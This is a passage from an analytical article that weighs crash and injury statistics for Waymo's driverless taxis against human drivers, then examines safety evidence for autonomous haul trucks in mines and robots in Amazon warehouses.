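Waymo's cars accounted for 89 of these 159 crashes, and 64 of the 89 had no human driver in the car. Waymo's driverless cars covered about 50 million miles in that time, so they had 1.28 crashes per million miles. For human drivers, police records from the same urban areas show 901,525 vehicles in crashes over 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million miles.

Both figures count vehicles in crashes, so a collision between two human drivers adds two to the human total. Official summaries often count crashes instead. For 2022, Waymo gives national rates of 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing a taxi fleet's crashed-vehicle rate with the national crash rate would make the fleet look much worse than it is.

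The result depends heavily on the researchers' judgement about which crashes were reportable. The sample included 372 crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars. Counting all of them gives 7.4 crashes per million miles, 83% above the human rate, while counting only the 25 definite cases gives 0.5, 88% below it. Waymo's rate would equal the human rate if the researchers had wrongly dismissed 139 of the 308 crashes they considered too minor.

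A mistake that large seems unlikely. Company reports mentioned police involvement in 68% of the crashes coded yes, 42% of those coded maybe and 16% of those coded no. Although Teoh and colleagues take this as a sign that they counted too many crashes, the percentages imply that the police were involved in about 180 of the 736 crashes, slightly more than the 159 they counted. Police may turn up without filing a report, particularly when a driverless car is blocking the road. Even if Waymo's total rose in the same proportion, its rate would still be about 64% below the human one.

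### Who hit whom

A crash rate includes crashes that the machine could do little to prevent. The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection* describes a collision in Phoenix on 16 November 2026. A car travelling at speed struck a stopped Waymo taxi and pushed it into a second one. Three people went to hospital, one with life-threatening injuries. Both taxis would count as involved in a serious crash, although neither seems to have made a decision that affected it.

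Teoh and colleagues judged that Waymo's car was, or might have been, the main contributor in only ten of its 64 driverless crashes. They didn't make the same judgement for 900,000 human-driver crashes, so this result can't be compared with a human figure.

Rear-end collisions allow a better comparison, because the driver behind is usually the one who failed to keep a safe distance or brake in time. In two-vehicle crashes, human drivers ran into the vehicle ahead 0.43 times per million miles. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have done so about 22 times, but they did so twice, a reduction of 91%. Other drivers ran into the back of Waymo's cars 13 times, which is 40% below the human rate, though that difference could be due to chance. There is no sign here that odd braking by the cars causes more people to hit them. The much larger fall in crashes where the machine was behind is good evidence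 that it decides how much distance to keep and when to brake better than the average driver does.

For some other kinds of crash, there is too little data to compare driverless cars with human drivers reliably. Waymo's driverless cars had three reportable crashes with cyclists, slightly more per mile than human drivers, but their true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about 60% below the human rate to almost four times as high.

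### How much could be luck

Sixty-four crashes is a small number, and another 50 million miles of identical driving would probably produce a different count. If crashes happen independently at a steady average rate, the count follows a Poisson distribution. When the expected count is *μ*, the chance of exactly *k* crashes is *e*^(−*μ*)*μ*^*k*/*k*!, and the standard deviation is the square root of *μ*. Using 64 as the estimate of *μ* gives a standard deviation of 8 and a rough 95% range of 48 to 80, which is two standard deviations either side.

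An exact calculation gives 49 to 82 crashes, or about 1.0 to 1.6 per million miles. If the human rate of 4.06 is exactly right, Waymo's is 60% to 76% lower. Chance hardly affects the human rate, because a count of 901,525 has a standard deviation of about 950, or 0.1%.

Crashes that hurt somebody were 81% less frequent for Waymo's cars than for human drivers. That figure is based on only 14 Waymo crashes, so its range is wide, from 68% to 89%. In seven more Waymo crashes, the reports didn't establish how badly anyone was hurt. Even if somebody was injured in all seven, and in none of the human drivers' crashes with the same missing information, the reduction would still be about 72%.

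These ranges account only for chance, not for mistakes in coding or differences between the roads. They also assume that crashes are independent, which is a less reliable assumption for a fleet than for a city of human drivers, because one software fault could cause a cluster of crashes in a week. The figures describe the software that Waymo used up to the end of 2024, and a later version could be better or worse.

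The results also varied between cities. The ranges in this table come from the same Poisson calculation, treating each city's human rate as exact.

| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate | Difference | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower | 66% to 84% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower | 4% to 58% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower | 37% to 89% lower |
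| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% higher | 87% lower to 3.7 times as high |

We can conclude almost nothing from the Austin figure, because Waymo's cars had covered only about 555,000 driverless miles there and one fewer crash would have halved their rate. But Waymo's advantage in San Francisco is much smaller than in Phoenix, and luck is unlikely to explain all of that difference.

### Waymo's own figures

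The choice of human benchmark probably explains much of the San Francisco result. The IIHS researchers used mileage for the whole urban area, which includes Oakland and the suburbs, while Waymo's cars drove mostly in the city itself. Crash rates tend to be higher on dense city streets, so the comparison probably made human drivers look too safe.

Waymo's employees try to correct for this in the figures the company publishes. They give more weight to human crashes in the neighbourhoods where its taxis drive most, and they increase the human injury rate to allow for unreported crashes. The figures cover 271.3 million driverless miles up to the end of June 2026, more than five times the distance in the IIHS study. Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% lower than the rate of 3.77 for human drivers. Their rate of crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle was also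 82% lower, and their rate of crashes with a serious injury or a death was 95% lower.

The two studies agree closely on injury crashes overall but not within cities.

| City | Fewer injury crashes, IIHS (to 2024) | Fewer injury crashes, Waymo (to June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 81% | 71% |
| San Francisco | 76% | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 77% | 65% |
| All cities studied | 81% | 82% |

San Francisco has the smallest reduction of the three cities in one study and the largest in the other. Some of this is luck, since the IIHS figure for Los Angeles depends on two injury crashes. But the studies also use very different human benchmarks. For San Francisco, IIHS puts the human rate at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo puts it at 6.71. Allowing for unreported crashes would raise the IIHS figure only to about 1.9. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from the choice of streets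 and mileage data. Because these choices affect the benchmark so much, it would be useful for somebody outside the company to repeat the adjustment. Waymo publishes the data needed to do so, and journals have peer-reviewed its methods.

The adjustment for unreported crashes also affects the results substantially. Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported, based on a national estimate by NHTSA, and accepts that the share may differ between cities. Without the adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction 74%. In September 2026, Waymo announced that at least 841 people had avoided injury because of its cars. It calculated this by subtracting the injury crashes its cars had from the number it would expect from human drivers. Without the adjustment, the figure falls to about 510. Some adjustment is right because people do fail to report crashes, but the 841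 is an estimate that depends on the size of the adjustment.

Rear-end collisions are the most common type of injury crash for Waymo's cars. By June 2026 the cars had been in 88 of them, about half of their injury crashes, compared with the 169 expected from human drivers. The difference was much larger for injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, where Waymo's cars had 15 compared with an expected 404.

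### Is the human rate fair?

Several features of the human data could make the machine look better or worse than it is. The most obvious is that people don't report every crash. Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for this, while IIHS tries to remove the kinds of crash people don't report from the machine's record. If the "reasonable person" the IIHS researchers assume would report more crashes than real drivers do, their method makes the machine look worse than it is. In the extreme case, if they had removed only crashes below the legal reporting threshold and real drivers fail to report half of the rest, the true human rate would be about 8.1 and the rate for Waymo's cars would be 84% lower.

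Arizona drivers must report a crash that causes at least $300 of damage, while the threshold in California and Texas is $1,000. Police records in Phoenix may therefore include minor human crashes that the researchers would have excluded for a Waymo car. No one has published a separate estimate of this effect, but it could account for part of Waymo's large advantage in Phoenix.

The IIHS comparison excludes freeways for both Waymo and human drivers, so they don't bias the result. But the result doesn't cover the interstates and freeways where 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes in these areas happened. Waymo still has too few freeway miles for a separate comparison, so we can't assume its advantage on city streets holds at 65 mph.

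Even on ordinary streets, Waymo's taxis and human drivers drove in different places. Nearly half of Waymo's reportable crashes were on roads with a limit of 25 mph or less, compared with about 8% of human crashes. Serious injuries are less likely on slow roads, so this difference probably makes Waymo look better in the comparison. On the other hand, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human crashes, and people crash more often per mile late at night. If the taxis do more of their driving at night, the comparison is somewhat unfair to them. The size of each effect is unknown because the public records of human mileage don't separate the miles by speed limit or hour.

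Part of Waymo's advantage in injury rates may come from cars driving with nobody inside. Of the 64 Waymo cars in reportable crashes, 31 were empty. Crashes with an empty car involved a known or possible injury 19% of the time, compared with 45% for crashes with an occupied one. If both kinds of crash had hurt somebody 45% of the time, Waymo's injury rate would have been roughly 40% higher, and its advantage would have been about 74% instead of 81%. This is a rough estimate from small numbers, but it suggests that empty cars explain only a modest part of the advantage. Airbag deployments support this conclusion, since Waymo says its airbags fire whether or not anybody is in the car.

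Empty journeys also add traffic. At the rates IIHS measured, a driverless taxi could drive about three miles for every human-driven mile it replaced before total crashes rose. Waymo claims that its service would have to increase total traffic by more than 80% to cause a net increase in crashes. This understates its case, because with 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, its cars could drive more than five miles for each mile they replaced. But these limits apply only if passengers would otherwise have gone by car. If they would have walked or taken the bus, the taxi replaces no human driving, so any crashes it has add to the total.

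### Average, sober or professional

Both studies compare Waymo's cars with all drivers in the area. This is the right comparison for estimating what would happen if driverless taxis replaced a random selection of today's driving, but comparing them with competent drivers is a harder test.

Goodall estimates that sober, rested, attentive and cautious drivers crash about two-thirds as often as drivers as a whole. Applying that ratio to the IIHS figure gives these careful drivers a rate of roughly 2.7 crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate of 1.28 is 53% lower. Drivers with a child in the back seat crashed half as often as the careful drivers, which implies a rate of about 1.4. Waymo's rate is 6% below that, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

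Both corrections are rough, and Waymo's rate also includes crashes caused by drunk or careless drivers, which even a skilled driver can't always avoid. Still, the most careful human drivers quite possibly crash about as rarely as Waymo's cars did.

Insurance claims are better evidence about competence, because an insurer usually pays a liability claim only when its own driver was at least partly responsible. That normally excludes being hit while stopped at a red light. Waymo (2024) announced the results of a study it did with Swiss Re, a large insurance company, which supplied a human baseline from more than 500,000 claims over 200 billion miles. In 25.3 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than that baseline. The injury figure is based on only two claims, compared with the 26 expected from human drivers, so the plausible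 range is about 72% to 99%.

The same study tested whether newer vehicles explain the difference. Compared only with cars from model years 2018 to 2021, many of which have automatic braking and other driver assistance, Waymo's cars had 86% fewer property claims and 90% fewer injury claims. These reductions are about two percentage points smaller than those found without this restriction. This suggests that people would not do as well as Waymo's cars even with modern safety equipment, although not every car from those years has all of it.

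Waymo employed trained professional drivers to collect data before its cars drove alone. In an earlier Swiss Re study, these drivers had 45% fewer injury claims and 34% fewer property claims than the baseline over about 14.4 million miles of manual driving (Insurance Journal, 2023). If both studies' baselines are comparable, the driverless cars had roughly 85% fewer injury claims and 82% fewer property claims than the trained drivers.

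| Comparison driver | Fewer property damage claims for driverless cars | Fewer injury claims for driverless cars |
|---|---|---|
| All insured drivers | 88% | 92% |
| Drivers of 2018 to 2021 models | 86% | 90% |
| Waymo's trained drivers (estimated) | 82% | 85% |

The last row is the least reliable because it compares results from different years and possibly different streets. Waymo's drivers also knew that their employer was recording them, and they had no passengers asking them to hurry. Both conditions probably made them safer than ordinary taxi drivers, and so a demanding benchmark. Waymo says no public data cover taxi and ride-hailing drivers well enough for a direct comparison. This gap matters for workplace safety because those are the workers the machine replaces.

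Waymo had a financial interest in the claims studies, and Swiss Re may hope to insure such fleets. US insurers fund IIHS, which has less reason to favour driverless taxis, but its study still relied on Waymo's mileage and descriptions of crashes. Studies based on police reports and studies based on claims had similar results, which is reassuring because the two kinds of record have different faults. But if Waymo had overstated its mileage, all the results would be wrong in the same direction.

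### What the mileage shows about deaths

Deaths are much rarer than injuries, so comparing death rates takes far more driving. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how much, using the 2013 American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles.

If the chance of a death in any one mile is *F*, the chance of driving *n* miles without a death is (1 − *F*)^*n*. For human drivers, *F* is 0.0000000109. A fleet can be shown with 95% confidence to be no worse than human drivers if it drives so far without a death that a fleet with their death rate would have only a 5% chance of doing the same. Setting (1 − *F*)^*n* equal to 0.05 gives *n* = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − *F*), which is about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to drive that far.

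That is the easiest version of the test, because it assumes that nobody dies. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that measuring a death rate close to the human one to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles of driving, during which about 96 people would die. A fleet that was 20% safer than human drivers would need about 5 billion miles for an even chance of showing the difference, and 11 billion for an 80% chance.

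These distances made the problem look hopeless in 2016, but they are much shorter if the machine is much safer than human drivers. Suppose Waymo's cars have 80% fewer deaths per mile than the human rate Kalra and Paddock used. By a similar calculation, the fleet would have roughly an 87% chance of recording no more than two deaths in about 580 million miles, few enough to rule out the human rate. At two million miles a week, Waymo could cover the remaining distance in about three years.

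The evidence on deaths is inconclusive so far. Companies reported no fatal crashes involving any highly automated vehicle between July 2021 and December 2024, according to Teoh and colleagues. But fatal crashes are also rare among human drivers, who had about 2.2 per 100 million miles in the same areas, counting each vehicle involved. At that rate, human drivers covering Waymo's 50 million miles would have had an average of about one fatal crash, and a one in three chance of having none.

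By June 2026, the cars had driven more than five times as far, and human drivers would have had about six fatal crashes over that distance at the same rate. Waymo says its mileage is still too small to test deaths separately, so it reports them together with serious injuries. Its published figures imply about three crashes in the combined category, compared with an expected 58 for human drivers. This record would be strong evidence of fewer deaths if none of the three crashes was fatal, but weak evidence if all three were, because human drivers would have a 15% chance of having three or fewer fatal crashes by luck.

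Waymo also cites its reconstructions of fatal crashes, but they can't replace a count of deaths on the road. The large fall in serious injuries makes a fall in deaths likely, since many of the same crashes could cause either, but not certain, since a rare fault could still kill people. The death rate for human drivers may also change before the test is complete. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, partly because cars became safer.

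### Companies and trucks without a crash rate

All of these results concern Waymo. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* notes that it is the only major robotaxi operator that publishes its driverless miles, and American regulators require operators to report crashes but not mileage. The IIHS researchers found 41 reportable crashes involving driverless cars from Cruise, a General Motors company that stopped its driverless service in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Cruise's crash rate would have been twice the human rate if those cars had driven five million miles, but about a quarter of it if they had driven 40 million.

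Other companies' driverless taxis may not perform like Waymo's. A company with a good record has more reason to publish its mileage than a company with a bad one, so the available evidence may come from the best performer. Teoh and colleagues want regulators to require every operator to report monthly mileage, broken down by place and by whether a person was supervising. This seems a modest request, since the companies already have the information. It would also make the calculation quicker, which matters because three researchers can't keep reading every crash description as fleets grow.

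Even a complete crash rate would miss some bad decisions. Smart Cities Dive mentions Waymo cars driving into flooded streets, passing stopped school buses and getting in the way of emergency vehicles. Passing a stopped school bus doesn't appear in a crash rate unless it causes a crash, and delaying an ambulance may harm a patient who was never near the taxi. Regulators would need to count these events separately for machines and people, and the count for human drivers would be hard to get.

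Driverless freight trucks matter more to many workers than driverless taxis do, because driving a truck is a common and dangerous job. In 2025 the American company Aurora began carrying freight between Dallas and Houston in trucks with nobody at the wheel, but no study has compared driverless trucks with human drivers as thoroughly as IIHS compared Waymo's cars. The taxi results are a poor substitute because a loaded truck takes longer to stop, does more damage in a crash, and spends most of its time on the freeways that the taxi studies left out.

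Under Kalra and Paddock's method, a driverless truck fleet would need to drive 3.9 million miles without an injury to show with 95% confidence that its injury rate was no higher than the national rate they used, 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. A single injury would raise the requirement to about 6.2 million miles. That national rate covers all types of vehicles and roads, but a fair test would compare the trucks with professional drivers hauling similar loads on the same freeways. Freight companies already have much of the data for this in their insurance and mileage records, and could give it to researchers before they replace the drivers.

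## Whether automated mines and warehouses injure fewer workers

Injury rates at automated mines and warehouses are harder to interpret than crash rates for driverless taxis. The taxis use much the same streets as the drivers they replace, so their lower crash rate is mostly evidence of better driving. But a mine that switches to autonomous trucks also takes the drivers out of the cabs, changes its traffic rules and creates new jobs for technicians and controllers, all of which can affect its injury rate.

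### What goes into an injury rate

The expected number of injuries from collisions is the product of four numbers:

injuries = dangerous events × chance that each becomes a collision × people exposed per collision × chance that each person gets hurt

A dangerous event might be two vehicles heading for the same intersection. The truck's decisions mainly affect the second number in the table, because a collision often depends on whether the truck brakes in time. They also affect the first, since a truck that slows early gets into fewer dangerous events. The last two numbers depend mostly on who is nearby and what protects them. The figures in this table are invented.

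| Trucks | Dangerous events a year | Become collisions | People exposed per collision | Chance each gets hurt | Injuries a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With drivers | 1,000 | 2% | 2 | 25% | 10 |
| Autonomous, deciding equally well | 1,000 | 2% | 1 | 25% | 5 |
| Autonomous, deciding worse | 1,000 | 3% | 1 | 25% | 7.5 |

In the second row, removing the driver halves the injuries, although the truck's decisions are no better than the driver's. In the third row, the truck has 50% more collisions than the drivers did but still injures fewer people. Injuries would return to ten only if the truck had twice as many collisions as the drivers.

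The table overstates the benefit of automation because it assumes that everyone in a collision is equally likely to be hurt. Someone in a pickup is far more likely to be hurt than someone high up in a 200-tonne truck. If the truck driver's chance of injury is 5% and the pickup driver's is 45%, the 20 collisions still injure ten people, but removing the truck driver prevents only one of those injuries.

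Taking the driver out of a truck protects the driver but not the people nearby, as two fatal accidents in July 2026 illustrate. An American miner died when the haul truck he was operating collided with another, according to *July 6, 2026 Fatality* (2026), an alert from MSHA, the US mine safety regulator. If both trucks had been autonomous, the same collision would have killed nobody inside them. Later that month, a large truck reversed over a light vehicle carrying two workers at the Peak Downs coal mine in Queensland, killing one of them, according to Xinhua's *1 worker dead, 1 seriously injured after vehicle crushed* (2026). Xinhua doesn't say whether the truck had a driver, but an empty cab would not have protected the workers behind it.

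### The incident records at Jimblebar

*From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection* (Pascoe, McGough and Jansz, 2022) compares driver-operated and autonomous haul trucks at a Western Australian mine that was switching to autonomous haulage, using data from the financial years 2014 to 2018. The paper doesn't name the mine, but *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues, 2024) identifies it as Jimblebar, where the water cart collision happened. The researchers coded 1,223 incident reports from the company's database by hand and found 998 that involved a haul truck. For each kind of truck, they divided the number of incidents by the hours driven.

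The best-known result is that the site's haul truck incidents fell by 91%, from 589 per million hours in the first year to 51 in the last. Nearly all of the fall came in the final year, as the rate was still 540 the year before. Over the whole period, autonomous trucks had 866 incidents per million hours and trucks with drivers had 968, a difference of only 11%. Switching to autonomous trucks at those rates could not have cut the total by 91%, so most of the fall must have had other causes, such as improvements to the autonomous system, better roads or a change in what people reported.

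The yearly rates also don't fit the paper's overall average of 921 incidents per million hours. The highest yearly rate was 858, and an average can't exceed the highest year, so either some of the figures are wrong or the researchers calculated them from different hours. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues repeat the fall of more than 90% as an example of automation's safety benefits, but it deserves little weight until somebody reconciles the numbers.

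The direct comparison between the two kinds of truck is more useful, although the 11% difference could be due to chance. If the incidents are treated as independent, the range is from 21% fewer incidents to 1% more for the autonomous trucks. Breaking down the total shows larger differences. The rates below are the study's counts divided by the hours its overall rates imply, about 585,000 for trucks with drivers and 499,000 for autonomous trucks. The last row overlaps with the others because it groups incidents by hazard.

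| Incidents per million truck hours | Trucks with drivers | Autonomous trucks |
|---|---|---|
| All incidents | 968 | 866 |
| Injuries to truck drivers or technicians | 233 | 6 |
| Contact with another machine | 231 | 66 |
| Failure to give way to another haul truck | 127 | 0 |
| Incidents linked to road conditions | 55 | 233 |

Injuries fell by 97%, far more than incidents did. Most of the fall in injuries probably has little to do with decisions. The drivers' injuries were largely to backs, shoulders and necks, and Pascoe and colleagues link them to rough roads, long hours in the seat and the jolt when an excavator drops a heavy load into the truck. An autonomous truck takes the same jolts with nobody in the seat. The benefit to workers is large enough that a mine could reasonably automate for this reason alone.

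Autonomous trucks had 17% more non-injury incidents than trucks with drivers, about 860 per million hours compared with about 735. This doesn't show that the autonomous trucks made worse decisions, because incidents are recorded differently for the two kinds of truck. Three-quarters of the autonomous trucks' incidents were either lane breaches, in which the truck drifted outside its assigned path, or detections of a possible collision with another machine. The control system detects these events, but a driver might not report them.

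Other errors could make the autonomous trucks look safer than they are. The researchers first searched only for health and safety incidents and couldn't find some they had heard about. A significant portion of the autonomous trucks' incidents had been recorded as "financial", perhaps because nobody was in the damaged trucks. A manager who counted only safety incidents would therefore have overestimated the improvement. The three injuries in the autonomous category happened to people refuelling, testing and repairing trucks. They did not include the water cart driver's injury, although that collision happened at the same mine during the study period. The researchers gave each incident a single type, so they may have counted the collision as damage to a truck.

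### Where the trucks decided better, and where worse

The clearest improvement is in decisions about giving way. Drivers failed to give way to another haul truck 74 times, because they were unsure who had priority, forgot, or didn't see the other truck. Autonomous trucks never made this mistake, because the control system reserves each stretch of road for one truck at a time. Safe to Work's *Road rules reinforced after haul truck near miss* describes the same mistake at a coal mine in New South Wales, where a haul truck, apparently with a driver, entered a T-intersection at night at about 45 km/h without giving way to another. The two trucks stopped about four metres apart.

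Contact with other machines was also 71% less frequent for autonomous trucks. This drop is harder to attribute to the trucks, because many of the contacts with manned trucks happened when an excavator operator misjudged the height of the tray. Better positioning by autonomous trucks may have helped. Some contacts may also have gone unreported, because an autonomous truck has no driver to feel a knock and the excavator operator may be the only person who knows about it.

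Incidents linked to road conditions were about four times as frequent per hour for autonomous trucks as for trucks with drivers. Automatic recording probably explains some of the gap, but the records suggest that the autonomous trucks were more likely to slide in the wet. Pascoe and colleagues also describe how the slides happened. The trucks couldn't detect that a road was wet, so they depended on their traction controls and on people setting lower speed limits in the control system. In the early stages, a truck that reached a 20 km/h zone at 60 km/h slowed down immediately, which could itself cause a slide. A truck also stopped at once if it lost its radio connection or detected an object that might have been anything from a road divider to a tumbleweed.

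The most common hazard for trucks with drivers was the driver's lack of awareness, which contributed to about a quarter of incidents. For autonomous trucks it was the condition of the road, which contributed to a similar share. Roads were also slippery before automation, but drivers slowed down and warned each other over the radio, and these adjustments mostly went unrecorded. This supports the claim that someone or something has to monitor the road, which helps the case for keeping humans in charge but doesn't settle it. A sensor that measures grip, or a rule that slows every truck after rain, might work as well as a driver.

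People can also override a truck's correct warning. Pascoe and colleagues describe trucks that detected a windrow, a bank of earth, which nobody had added to the virtual map. The path could look clear to a technician checking the map. When the technician cleared the warning, the truck reversed over the bank.

### Comparing one mine with another

Brandon Craig, then in charge of BHP's iron ore mines in Western Australia, told investors in October 2022 that BHP's Jimblebar mine had 75% fewer "collision incidents" than the company's mines without autonomous trucks, according to AMSJ's *Mining giant accelerates automation after fewer accidents*. BHP used this figure to support a plan to haul about 85% of its ore in the state autonomously by 2027.

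Craig's figure is close to the 71% reduction in contact with other machines, but the two may not measure the same thing. Craig did not define a collision incident or state the period or hours covered. If the other mines averaged 40 collisions in four million truck hours and Jimblebar had ten in one million, Jimblebar would have had 75% fewer collisions but the same rate per truck hour.

Even a proper rate would not account for differences between the mines. Jimblebar might have wider roads, fewer light vehicles or gentler ramps than the others, and an autonomous mine usually restricts who may enter. The Western Australian mining company Fortescue, for example, admits only specially equipped vehicles and trained people to its autonomous zones. Rio Tinto has reported a tenfold difference in near misses between its autonomous and manned sites, which Burgess-Limerick and colleagues also cite.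 The difference is too large to dismiss easily, but near misses depend on what people notice and report, and both companies were describing an investment they had already made.

Jimblebar's give-way record, BHP's collisions and Rio Tinto's near misses all suggest that autonomous fleets have fewer conflicts between vehicles, and it is unlikely that all of these figures are wrong about the direction. It is uncertain how large the difference is and how much of it comes from the trucks rather than from emptier roads.

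### "Operated as designed"

Burgess-Limerick and colleagues also reviewed 53 short summaries of autonomous truck incidents, which the Western Australian regulator published between January 2010 and May 2021 so that other mines could learn from them. The summaries can show how incidents happen, but they can't be used to calculate an incident rate because they don't cover every incident or record how many hours the trucks operated.

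Ten summaries describe a truck losing traction. In one, from July 2017, an empty truck was going down a curved ramp at 47 km/h when its rear wheels began to slide. It braked moderately and slowed to 9 km/h while staying in its lane. Then it left its programmed path, which triggered its strongest braking, and slid for another four seconds before hitting a windrow. Somebody had put too much water on the ramp. An analysis of the data found that the truck had "operated as designed".

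Burgess-Limerick and colleagues suggest that emergency braking may not have been the best response to a slide. Braking and steering share a tyre's limited grip, so harder braking leaves less grip for steering. If a wet road allows a maximum acceleration of *g*, braking *b* and cornering *c* must satisfy *b*² + *c*² ≤ *g*².

Suppose the grip limit *g* is 2 metres per second squared and a truck is rounding a level bend with a radius of 100 metres at 36 km/h. Following the bend takes 1 metre per second squared, which leaves about 1.7 for braking. If the truck brakes at 1.7, it stops within about 29 metres and stays in its lane. If it brakes at the full 2, it has no grip left for turning, so it travels in a straight line and stops after 25 metres, about three metres outside its lane. In February 2016, a truck that had lost traction held its lane for about 45 metres, then braked heavily, slid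 for 20 metres and came to rest about four metres outside its planned lane.

Hard braking is still the right decision if a person is directly ahead and four metres could save them, but not if the danger is a vehicle in the next lane. A truck programmed to brake as hard as it can whenever it leaves its path will do so in both cases. "Operated as designed" therefore means only that the truck followed its rules, and investigators may stop there when they should be asking whether the rules were any good.

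Accidents in which trucks slide also show how much an empty cab matters. In May 2018, an autonomous truck slid from a wet surface onto a dry one, turned about 90 degrees and rolled onto its cab side. The Government of British Columbia recorded that in December 2025 a loaded haul truck in the province slid into another, and one of the operators needed first aid for back injuries. Six months later, the Government of British Columbia (2026) listed two unloaded autonomous trucks that slid on ramps, spun 180 degrees and stopped in the opposite lane. Neither entry mentions an injury, but one of the trucks had slid beside a grader, which normally has an operator inside.

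### When other drivers trust the truck

The most common incident, described in 18 of the regulator's 53 summaries, was a person driving into the stretch of road that the control system had reserved for an autonomous truck, which made the truck brake. Seven of the 18 ended in a collision. That proportion probably overstates how often such encounters end in a collision, because the regulator is more likely to write about a collision than about a truck that stopped in time. At Jimblebar alone, Pascoe and colleagues counted 135 detections of a possible collision.

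In several of these cases, the driver was using a display that shows where the autonomous trucks are going. One water cart driver misread a truck's position on the map and stopped three metres from it. Another driver was zooming out to find a truck's path when the truck's headlights turned towards the driver's vehicle. A third lost track of the road while looking at a screen mounted between the front seats. Mines install these displays to help drivers predict what a truck will do. Drivers could once do this partly by talking to the truck's driver on the radio. Reading a map while driving is a poor replacement, and a better display would probably prevent some of these incidents without any change to the truck.

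Burgess-Limerick and colleagues suspect a different cause for the unreported near miss of January 2018, when a light vehicle passed less than ten metres from an autonomous truck. They doubt that anyone could fail to notice a haul truck at that distance, and think the driver probably expected it to stop and drove through deliberately. This is over-trust, similar to the automation bias found among doctors, except that the driver wasn't supervising the machine.

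A reliable truck can encourage nearby drivers to take risks that cancel out its safety advantage. As an invented example, suppose drivers cut in front of manned trucks 100 times a year and the trucks fail to stop once in 100 times, causing one collision a year. Autonomous trucks fail only once in 400 times, but drivers learn this and cut in 500 times a year. There would then be 1.25 collisions a year, a quarter more than before, even though the trucks are four times as reliable. The evidence for over-trust near haul trucks is one incident, and nobody recorded the driver's reasons. The danger is still plausible, because a truck that always stops on a dry road may not be able to stop on a wet one. Mines could easily test for over-trust by counting how often vehicles make their autonomous trucks brake and checking whether the number rises as workers get used to the trucks.

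### Restarts, repairs and control rooms

Autonomous trucks stop when they lose their radio connection, and several incidents happened when they started again. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 286* describes a near miss after a communications trailer failed. Two trucks stopped only because other vehicles nearby had lost their connection, and the system was keeping the trucks at a safe distance. Everyone thought the trucks had lost their own connection and couldn't move, and two operators went to drive them away by hand. When somebody switched off the last of the disconnected vehicles, the trucks sounded their horns twice and drove on. One operator got into the cab and took control, and the other jumped out of the way.

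*Implications of an autonomous truck incident*, in Australia's Mining Monthly, describes a similar incident at Goonyella, a coal mine in Queensland. An excavator operator had climbed out during an outage and was returning to the cab when the connection came back. An autonomous truck that had been waiting to be loaded reversed into the excavator, but nobody was hurt. The state's chief inspector of coal mines said the equipment had no defects, while a union safety representative argued that no vehicle should operate while a worker is on the ground nearby. Both could be right. The autonomous trucks resumed their last command, whereas a human driver returning from a break would probably look behind before reversing and would not normally drive off while a colleague was climbing the ladder.

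These incidents happened during tasks that automation created, so a comparison of driving alone would miss them. *From truck driver to systems engineer* (Pascoe, 2023) reports interviews with 25 workers at a Western Australian mine whose jobs had changed because of automation. People there still built the virtual maps, cleared objects that the trucks had detected, and called trucks in to be loaded.

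Control room work also carries safety risks. One controller told Pascoe that a single person looked after about 25 trucks on average, whereas a manned operation would have 40 drivers who could think for themselves. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues cite another researcher, who often saw controllers work up to six hours without a break and stay past the end of a 12-hour shift. Automation can therefore leave a mine with a fatigue problem, and a tired controller's mistakes can affect the whole fleet. Controllers also risk neck and arm strain from badly placed screens and constant mouse use, and a count of haul truck injuries would not include these strains.

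Public information about newer fleets consists mostly of reports of individual incidents. Less than a month after BHP announced that 33 autonomous trucks were fully in operation at Escondida, its copper mine in Chile, a union there warned of "a huge risk to the safety of workers" (Cambero, Siniawski and colleagues, *Escondida mine union warns of self-driving truck accidents*). BHP replied that an accident between a truck and a mechanical shovel had exposed nobody to danger. This didn't address the union's concern about the chance of a collision, or the truck's decisions.

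Better data should be possible because the fleets are now large. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *Autonomous vehicles may become mainstream in mines before they do* that the Chinese company CiDi has more than 1,700 autonomous vehicles at about 30 quarries and coal mines. If each worked 5,000 hours a year, the fleet would match all the driving in the Jimblebar study in about seven weeks. Comparing the injury rate for those vehicles with the rate for manned trucks at similar mines, using the same definitions, would be more useful than gathering more incident reports.

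### Robots in Amazon's warehouses

A larger study, *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2025), compared injuries at 141 Amazon fulfilment centres, some with robots and some without, between 2016 and 2020. Robots were associated with 40% fewer severe injuries, defined as those that made the worker miss days of work, and 77% more non-severe injuries.

The study's design addresses a weakness of the mining evidence. *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Ravindran, Burtch and Greenwood, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, lists it as "difference-in-differences-in-differences". The method compares changes instead of levels. Suppose, with invented figures, that severe injuries fell from 5 to 3.6 per 100 workers at centres that installed robots but rose from 5 to 6 at centres without them. A before-and-after comparison would attribute a 28% reduction to the robots. But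 if injuries would otherwise have risen to 6 at the robotic centres too, the robots reduced them by 40%. A third difference adds another contrast, such as one between busy and quiet seasons, to remove the effects of other changes that occurred only at the robotic centres.

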